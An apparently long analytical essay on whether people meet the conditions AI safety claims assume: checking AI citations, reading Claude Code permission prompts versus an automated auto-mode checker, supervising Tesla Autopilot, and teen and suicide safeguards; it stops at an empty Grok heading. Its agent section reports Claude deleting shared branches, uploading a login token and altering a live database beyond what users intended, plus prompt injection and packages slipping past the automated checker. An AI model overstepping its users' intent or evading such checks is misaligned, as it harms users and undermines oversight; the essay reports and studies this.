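The database shows that training, professional duty and the threat of punishment don't bring compliance to 100%. It can't show what the rate is. The number of documented cases is the product of three things:

documented cases = drafts with an invented citation × share not corrected before filing × share that a court notices and writes about

The number of known court filings with invented citations depends on how many drafts contain them, what share of those drafts lawyers file uncorrected, and what share of those filings courts notice. Only the second factor reflects checking, so the count alone can't show how often lawyers check. Suppose 500 such filings are known and courts notice half of them, so lawyers filed 1,000. Lawyers could have started with 10,000 faulty drafts and corrected 90% of them, or started with 1,000 and checked none.

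Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page by a company that sells software to lawyers, compares about 955 documented problems in American filings with some 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or one per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI, and, as Clio says, the 955 exclude errors that nobody caught. A more useful count, of cases that involved AI, may be coming. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. Measuring how often people check would also require knowing how many of the drafts contained an invented case before anyone looked.

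*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites older tests in which commercial legal research tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries, and general-purpose models on at least 58%. Hicks cites a survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI at work. If drafts contained invented cases at anything like those rates, the counts would include far more than a few hundred lawyers' errors a year, unless lawyers caught most of them or courts missed most of them. Probably both happen, but the counts don't show how much each contributes.

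The same problem makes it hard to interpret a recent fall in cases. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth when Robert interviewed him. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem overall. That is plausible, but if he's right, the fall isn't evidence that lawyers check more. Research on older models doesn't quite fit his explanation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent decline in invented citations across GPT models, and *Commit or Abstain?* cites a finding that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is now well behind the frontier, so newer models may do better.

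Errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. A lawyer can check that a case exists by looking up the citation, but has to read the case to catch a made-up quotation. That takes longer, and a busy judge may not do it either.

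### Do disclaimers change anything?

The generic reminder that a chatbot can make mistakes had no effect in the trial with medical students that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Most users have seen the reminder hundreds of times, and it looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

People may be less likely to accept a chatbot's answer if it contains a warning. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

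Warnings can also make people reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic questions and estimation tasks, first alone and then with a language model's advice. A disclaimer and two other measures meant to discourage blind reliance reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model. If a disclaimer makes users doubt everything equally, they catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. This may be worthwhile when users ask about a drug dose, but not when they ask for a recipe.

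Chatbots now rarely include medical disclaimers in their answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions to successive generations of models and found a medical disclaimer in about 26% of answers from 2022 models, but in fewer than 1% from 2025 models. There is a decent case for dropping boilerplate that users ignore, particularly as answers improve. But the warning not to rely on the output now appears mostly in the terms of use, which hardly anyone reads, rather than beside the answer a user might act on.

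### What helps people check

In the Oxford transcripts, some people without medical training checked the chatbot's answers well. One participant deliberately withheld a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. Another, given a kidney stone scenario, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered it back to a correct conclusion. People also reject some bad arguments. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. Presumably more would have adopted mistaken advice that was fluent and well argued.

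In Anthropic's data, users who built on earlier replies, instead of taking the first one and moving on, were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic therefore recommends staying in the conversation, but its data are only correlational. People who care about getting something right probably both continue the conversation and question the reasoning, and telling a hurried user to send more messages may not make them more skeptical.

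Knowing the subject seems to help more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students in which those with a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming conditions. The trials differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognize a plausible diagnosis, and the Oxford participants had trouble with both. Laypeople may not be able to rank the answers they get. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave uniformly favorable ratings to health answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though the sample was tiny.

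A developer can design a chatbot so that users need less medical knowledge to use it well. Google's researchers tested this in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial they offered to 5,960 adults through the Google Health app. Some participants got a chatbot with minimal instructions, while others got one of two agents that led them through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's situation, and about equally safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. The study had no group without AI, and feeling prepared right after a chat doesn't mean a patient was better off at the appointment. But the agents don't leave users to guess which facts matter, and a doctor can correct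 the AI's mistakes at the appointment.

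## Do people supervising AI agents and driver assistance catch the errors?

Someone who supervises an AI agent, or a car that steers itself, has to catch a mistake before the software carries it out or very soon afterwards, whereas a chatbot's user can take as long as they like to check an answer before acting on it. Coding agents give people a chance to catch mistakes through permission prompts. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. These prompts protect the user only if they read each request, understand what it would do and refuse the dangerous ones.

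AI agents make mistakes for their supervisors to catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some from the company's internal log. Claude deleted branches of shared code after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In each case it was working on the user's task but went further than the user intended. An agent can also do damage by following instructions that someone has planted in a file or web page, an attack known as prompt injection.

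### One dangerous prompt among many

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans would no longer ask for approval by default. They would use a setting called auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for, and the dangerous command did not run even if they approved it.

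People refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved. It missed 116 others, and testers blocked six of those, or about 5%. Putting an average tester behind the check would have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 to 943, which is little benefit for interrupting someone dozens of times.

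Anthropic was justifying a new default that many of its users would welcome, so the study deserves close scrutiny. Its biggest weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own code. A developer who could lose a week's work has a better reason to read the prompt than someone paid to complete a session. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. It's hard to say which effect is larger, but even if developers on real projects rejected three times as many such commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

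The decline over a session is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to swap in the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click quickly.

The commands may also have favored the automated check. Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, and real cases are often less clear. When the company tried an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, it missed 17%, compared with 11% in the tester study. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior, but wanted more independent evidence that auto mode is as safe as Anthropic believes.

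### What developers do on real projects

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. This doesn't show that they are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan because they want something different, and a plan is much easier to read than a command.

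Users' settings are better evidence because they show how often no permission prompt appears. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. About 62% of users have either turned these checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow almost any command.

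If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompts are on, and such commands are equally common in all sessions, the overall catch rate is about 10%, because sessions with prompts off have no checks. The true figure could be higher or lower. Some people presumably turn prompts off because they run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm.

Developers do somewhat better, by their own account. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing each request defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to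 click something".

In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, they check most carefully where it matters most, and a low average compliance rate would make their supervision look worse than it is. The tester study gives little reason to count on this, since its clearly dangerous command should have made people stop. Still, the survey volunteers were describing their own projects, where they may well behave differently from the testers.

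Some approval prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to spot an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The sample includes only reported failures, so it can't show how often review prevented damage.

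### Watching instead of approving

People who let an AI agent act without approving each action may still be watching it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic released in February 2026, found that new Claude Code users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer reviewing each action and instead stepping in when something needs correcting.

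The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the same users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still had no interruption. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more steering. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that some of the shift towards automatic approval may be people changing a default they never liked.

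A user might interrupt Claude because it has chosen a clumsy way to write a function, so an interruption isn't necessarily a safety check. Watching an agent works reasonably well when a mistake develops slowly or is easy to undo, but a command that wipes a database may finish before anyone can stop it.

Anthropic has also tried to compare actual harm under manual approval and auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level the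 company tested.

These percentages don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions, because Anthropic looked only at flagged ones and doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and if they follow that advice, the most dangerous work will tend to be in the manual group. The comparison is some evidence for auto mode, but much weaker evidence than the tester study.

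### When the prompts are plain and often bad

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language.

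Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. It probably helped that the descriptions were easy to understand, the session lasted only a few minutes, and more than a third of the prompts were bad. Real coding sessions have far fewer dangerous prompts, and the research on rare targets described earlier suggests that people would miss a larger share of them.

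Yan's participants may also have had different ideas about what counted as a mistake. Of those who decided on each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but hardly anyone would mind. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. So some approvals that Yan counts as failures were choices a user might defend. But about a third let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, which is harder to defend.

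### Drivers who are supposed to be watching

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed with the American regulator, Tesla holds the driver responsible for keeping their hands on the wheel "at all times", watching the road and intervening when necessary. The car steers without needing approval first, so the driver has to notice problems without being prompted.

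The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside about half because it lacked data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident. Driver misuse seemed to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

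NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could estimate this. The time was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was ten seconds or more. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

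These numbers describe drivers who crashed, so they don't give a compliance rate. A driver who looked up and braked in time usually wouldn't appear in the data. They also don't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. NHTSA says the actual crash rate is uncertain because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

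The investigation found that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for monitoring engagement. A compliance rate calculated from Tesla's monitoring system would have counted them as compliant until they crashed. The developer of an AI agent could likewise count inattentive users as compliant if it treated every click on "approve" as a review.

NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, while competing systems paused and resumed on their own. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" suggested they didn't need to. It concluded that weak controls on a system that inspired high confidence had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

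Tesla didn't agree with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled 2,031,220 cars to settle the matter. The recall was a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

The update may not have solved the problem. After 20 crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the fix applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency tested cars with the cabin camera obscured, it found no difference before and after the update in when the warnings began.

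### A jury divides the fault

The best-known lawsuit over Autopilot concerns an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV with Dillon Angulo, who survived.

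In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement and argues that carmakers shouldn't have to pay for reckless drivers' actions. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

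Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, warns that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award.

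### The newer system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) handles more of the driving than Autopilot, including turns and route-following, but the driver must still watch. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact, so a driver who waited for an alert would have reacted too late.

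NHTSA upgraded that inquiry, which covers about 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis in March 2026. This stage typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which counted the inquiry as the third investigation of the system then under way. Another investigation concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. When it opened in October 2025, the agency was reviewing 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

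*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes filings from this November about fatal crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on. A system being on doesn't mean that it caused the crash, or that a more attentive driver would have prevented it. In June, for example, a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. Federal investigators later said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

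### Why supervision weakens

Automation bias, or too much trust in an automated system, can lead to two kinds of error. A person may follow a bad suggestion, as when a developer approves a destructive command. A person may also fail to act because the system hasn't raised an alarm, as when a driver doesn't brake because the car didn't. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rule on human oversight of high-risk systems.

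Trusting a system that is nearly always right can be reasonable, for the same reason that skipping checks on a chatbot's answers can be. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds, a developer spends almost three hours reading for each dangerous command that comes up. A developer who skips the reading usually gets away with it, and drivers learn from each uneventful trip that they can usually get away with not watching closely.

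When an agent makes fewer mistakes, its users have less reason to look for them, so some of the safety gain is lost. But if users already miss 86% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, missing all of them would raise the harm by only about 16%. A developer who halved the number of dangerous commands would therefore keep most of the benefit.

Repetition probably makes people miss more errors, since they stop noticing a message that always looks the same. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few phone users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they install an app. The effects of repetition and rarity are hard to separate in Anthropic's experiment, because a tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has also learned that dangerous ones are rare.

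Quick reactions matter most on the road. In 50 of the 109 crashes that NHTSA timed, even an attentive driver would have had less than five seconds to see the hazard and respond. A driver searching the floor for a phone can easily look away for that long. A coding agent's permission prompt stays open until the user answers, so the user has as long as they need, but they are often busy with something else and want the agent to continue.

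People can also look carefully and still get it wrong. Yan's participants approved about 40% of the overreaching actions that they had just seen described in plain words. Most of them had presumably read the prompt and thought the action was fine, so a reminder to pay attention wouldn't have helped much.

### Fewer prompts, better prompts

If too many prompts wear people out, sending fewer may help. Yan tested two ways of doing this. In one, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. In the other, users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

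| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions among them | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |
| Model decides which actions to ask about | 10 | 7 | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 5.7 | 39.6% |

The model passed all seven overreaching actions to the user and removed eight harmless prompts, but users blocked no more overreach than people who saw every action. Participants who set rules did worse than both of these groups. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already done the careful part. Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

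The sessions were too short for fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts might help more over a full working day. But the experiment suggests that people won't necessarily make good use of the attention they save. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

Better approval prompts are a more promising idea for coding agents, where many requests are nearly unreadable. Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequential actions easier to review and showing clearly whether the user can undo them. They also want tools to let people reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, and to stop treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. But even a clear description of an action can leave out what someone needs to judge it, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out, that information may not be in the action itself.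 For example, sending a file to a colleague looks harmless unless the user remembers that the agent copied customer records into it an hour earlier.

### Monitoring the supervisor

A car can check whether the driver is paying attention and stop offering assistance if they aren't. This is better than a warning in the manual because drivers have to pay attention to keep the assistance. It works only if the car actually measures attention, though, and the drivers in the crashes NHTSA reviewed had satisfied Tesla's monitoring. A fix that owners have to opt into will also tend to miss the drivers who need it most.

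Coding tools could copy the idea by occasionally showing a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic's vendor did, and slowing down or restricting users who approve it. Users would then see dangerous requests more often and get feedback they otherwise almost never get. Many developers would hate this, and some would turn off approval prompts altogether, so a company would have to test whether it did more good than harm.

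### Automated checks and limits on damage

In auto mode, a second model does most of the reviewing instead of the user. It reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, and blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would extend auto mode as the default to most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

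An automated check doesn't get tired after 50 prompts, and it interrupts people much less. The earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that it missed, and in most of them the check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't clearly authorize deleting other people's work. Everyone who uses the check also shares the same blind spots, unlike people who review actions individually, so an attack that gets past it once may work on many people. Willison gives the example of a malicious software package disguised as a normal step in running tests, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

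*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) looked at five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely control. Anthropic lets users adjust some of what its automated check blocks, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is much more reasonable than expecting them to read every prompt, because it comes up less often and developers usually know when they are working on a live system. But nobody has shown that people do these reviews, and someone used to letting Claude run may forget to go back to reviewing changes.

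Developers can also limit the damage from an undetected mistake. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed relies on backups to recover from an agent's errors, along with version control, which keeps earlier copies of code. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. These measures work whether or not anyone reads the prompts, but they have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new ability needs its own configuration and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

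## Do users keep to age limits and banned uses?

Some users may break age limits and bans because they don't want to comply, such as a curious 12-year-old or someone who wants a banned image. Others break a rule without knowing it exists, or while they are in no state to think about rules. This happens even though refraining from something sounds easier than checking an answer, which takes skill, or reading a permission prompt, which takes attention.

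### Teenagers and chatbots

OpenAI allows users from age 13 with a parent's permission, and Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and often serve as companions, stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025.

Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* describes a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 64% had used a chatbot and more than a quarter did so daily. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that schoolwork was one of the main reasons, but that 12% of teenagers, or nearly one in five of those who had used a chatbot, had received emotional support from one.

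Most of this use is within OpenAI's minimum age. Pew Research Center didn't survey anyone under 13, so its results can't show how many children below the limit use ChatGPT, or how many of the older ones have permission. Parents who have never heard of chatbots are unlikely to have given permission, but only 4% of the parents Pew surveyed had heard nothing about them. Another 41% had heard only a little, and some of them may not understand what they would be permitting.

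OpenAI predicted the emotional use, and wrote in August 2025 that people were turning to ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support. A teenager who uses it this way isn't breaking a rule or trying to get around one, so a safety claim has to cover that use.

### Guessing a user's age

A birth date typed into a form is weak evidence of age, so OpenAI also estimates users' ages. Since August 2026, it has automatically placed people in a separate version of ChatGPT if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. A 15-year-old who claims to be 25 may still get the teen protections, as may an 11-year-old who claims to be 14, although OpenAI designed those protections for older children.

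TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) cautions that age prediction has limits. To judge how serious they are, an auditor needs to know the share of minors the system treats as adults and the share of adults it treats as minors. A single accuracy figure can hide both. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 are minors. A system that identifies 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 adults is 94.5% accurate. A system that classified everyone as an adult would be 90% accurate but would identify none of the minors.

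The developer can catch more minors by flagging people on weaker evidence, but then more adults are put in the restricted version and have to prove their age. Some will reasonably object to handing over an identity document. A developer that wants to keep these adults happy has a commercial reason to let more minors through.

Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures are reassuring about typical teenagers but much less informative about the heaviest users, who matter more if safeguards weaken in long conversations. They presumably also leave out teenagers whom OpenAI mistakes for adults.

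When ChatGPT suggested a break, nearly half of the teenagers paused or left within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. OpenAI counts this as a sign that its measures work, but some of the teenagers would have stopped anyway. Only a comparison with similar chats without a reminder could show how many.

### Parental controls

Parents can link their account to a teenager's, block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off features such as voice mode. They can't read the conversations, but they may get an alert about possible self-harm or an eating disorder. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* notes that teenagers can unlink the account, but the parent is notified if they do.

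It's unclear how many families use the controls. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published five months after the controls came out, reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no number. Even a count of linked accounts would need to be compared with the number of teenagers on ChatGPT, and would be most useful if it excluded families who later disconnected.

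Even after accounts are linked, an alert helps only if the system recognizes the danger and sends the alert in time to a parent who knows what to do. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested part of this process through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and triggered no alerts. They tried more than 4,000 prompts in all, before and after the teen version launched. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

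OpenAI replied that the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work. It said that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have finished before alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts for long enough and still got no timely alert. 凤凰网 reports that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced one.

If OpenAI is right, the test was partly unfair, but it also exposed another hidden condition. A parent who links the accounts one evening because of something a child just said may not be covered until the next day. Parents are especially likely to set up the controls when something has just frightened them, so OpenAI should at least tell them about the delay. The tests don't measure how often alerts fail for families who linked their accounts months ago.

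### Suicide and self-harm

OpenAI forbids using its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

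ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% comes to 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. By February 2026 OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of those would be 1.35 million, though the share may have changed. The total over a year would be larger than either figure unless the same people showed these signs every week.

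The estimate doesn't measure how many people broke the rule, because telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts doesn't promote or facilitate suicide. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to respond to such messages with support. Asking for help to carry out a plan is closer to what the company forbids, but the estimate doesn't separate the two. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since people who don't use chatbots have such thoughts too.

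OpenAI produced the estimate by writing detailed definitions of the warning signs with help from clinicians, then using an automated system to look for them in real traffic. The company warns that the results may change materially as its methods improve. Because the signs are so rare, small error rates have a large effect on the estimate. If 0.10% of users showed these signs, and the system found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, the estimate would be about 0.15%, and a third of the people counted would be false alarms. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

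Even if the true number is half of OpenAI's estimate, hundreds of thousands of people have these conversations each week. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it had expected such conversations for years. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing the company over what ChatGPT told him.

Threatening to close accounts would do little for most of these users. A person in crisis is unlikely to check a usage policy first, and losing the account could cut them off from the one place where they have asked for help. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could ban accounts or contact the police. It said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*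 describes a tiny group of reviewers that can't keep up with the disturbing material.

### The unstated condition: keep it short

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which meant that its safety depended partly on users keeping their chats short. ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions, but users wouldn't know from a suggestion to rest that the safeguards might be weakening.

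Users couldn't reliably have met the condition even if they had known about it. Ending a long conversation and starting a new one would have restored the safeguards, but ChatGPT might then have missed the warning signs in the old chat. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in the same statement and said it was researching ways to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone mentions suicide in one chat and later opens another.

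The condition that chats stay short is also likely to fail when it matters most, because someone who is lonely and desperate may write for hours.

OpenAI has since worked on the model instead of asking users to change. In October 2025 it tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated graders rated 91% of the responses as meeting its standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. The test cases were deliberately hard, so multiplying the failure rates by 1.2 million would not give the number of bad answers. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, because the clinicians who rated responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

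OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives no new estimate of how many users are affected. It reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in internal tests. A model that is already 95% reliable can't improve by 50%, so the new tests must have been harder than the October ones or have measured something else. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The second would leave far fewer people with an unsafe answer. OpenAI still calls recognizing risk that builds up slowly a difficult, long-term challenge.

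### Grok and the undressing requests

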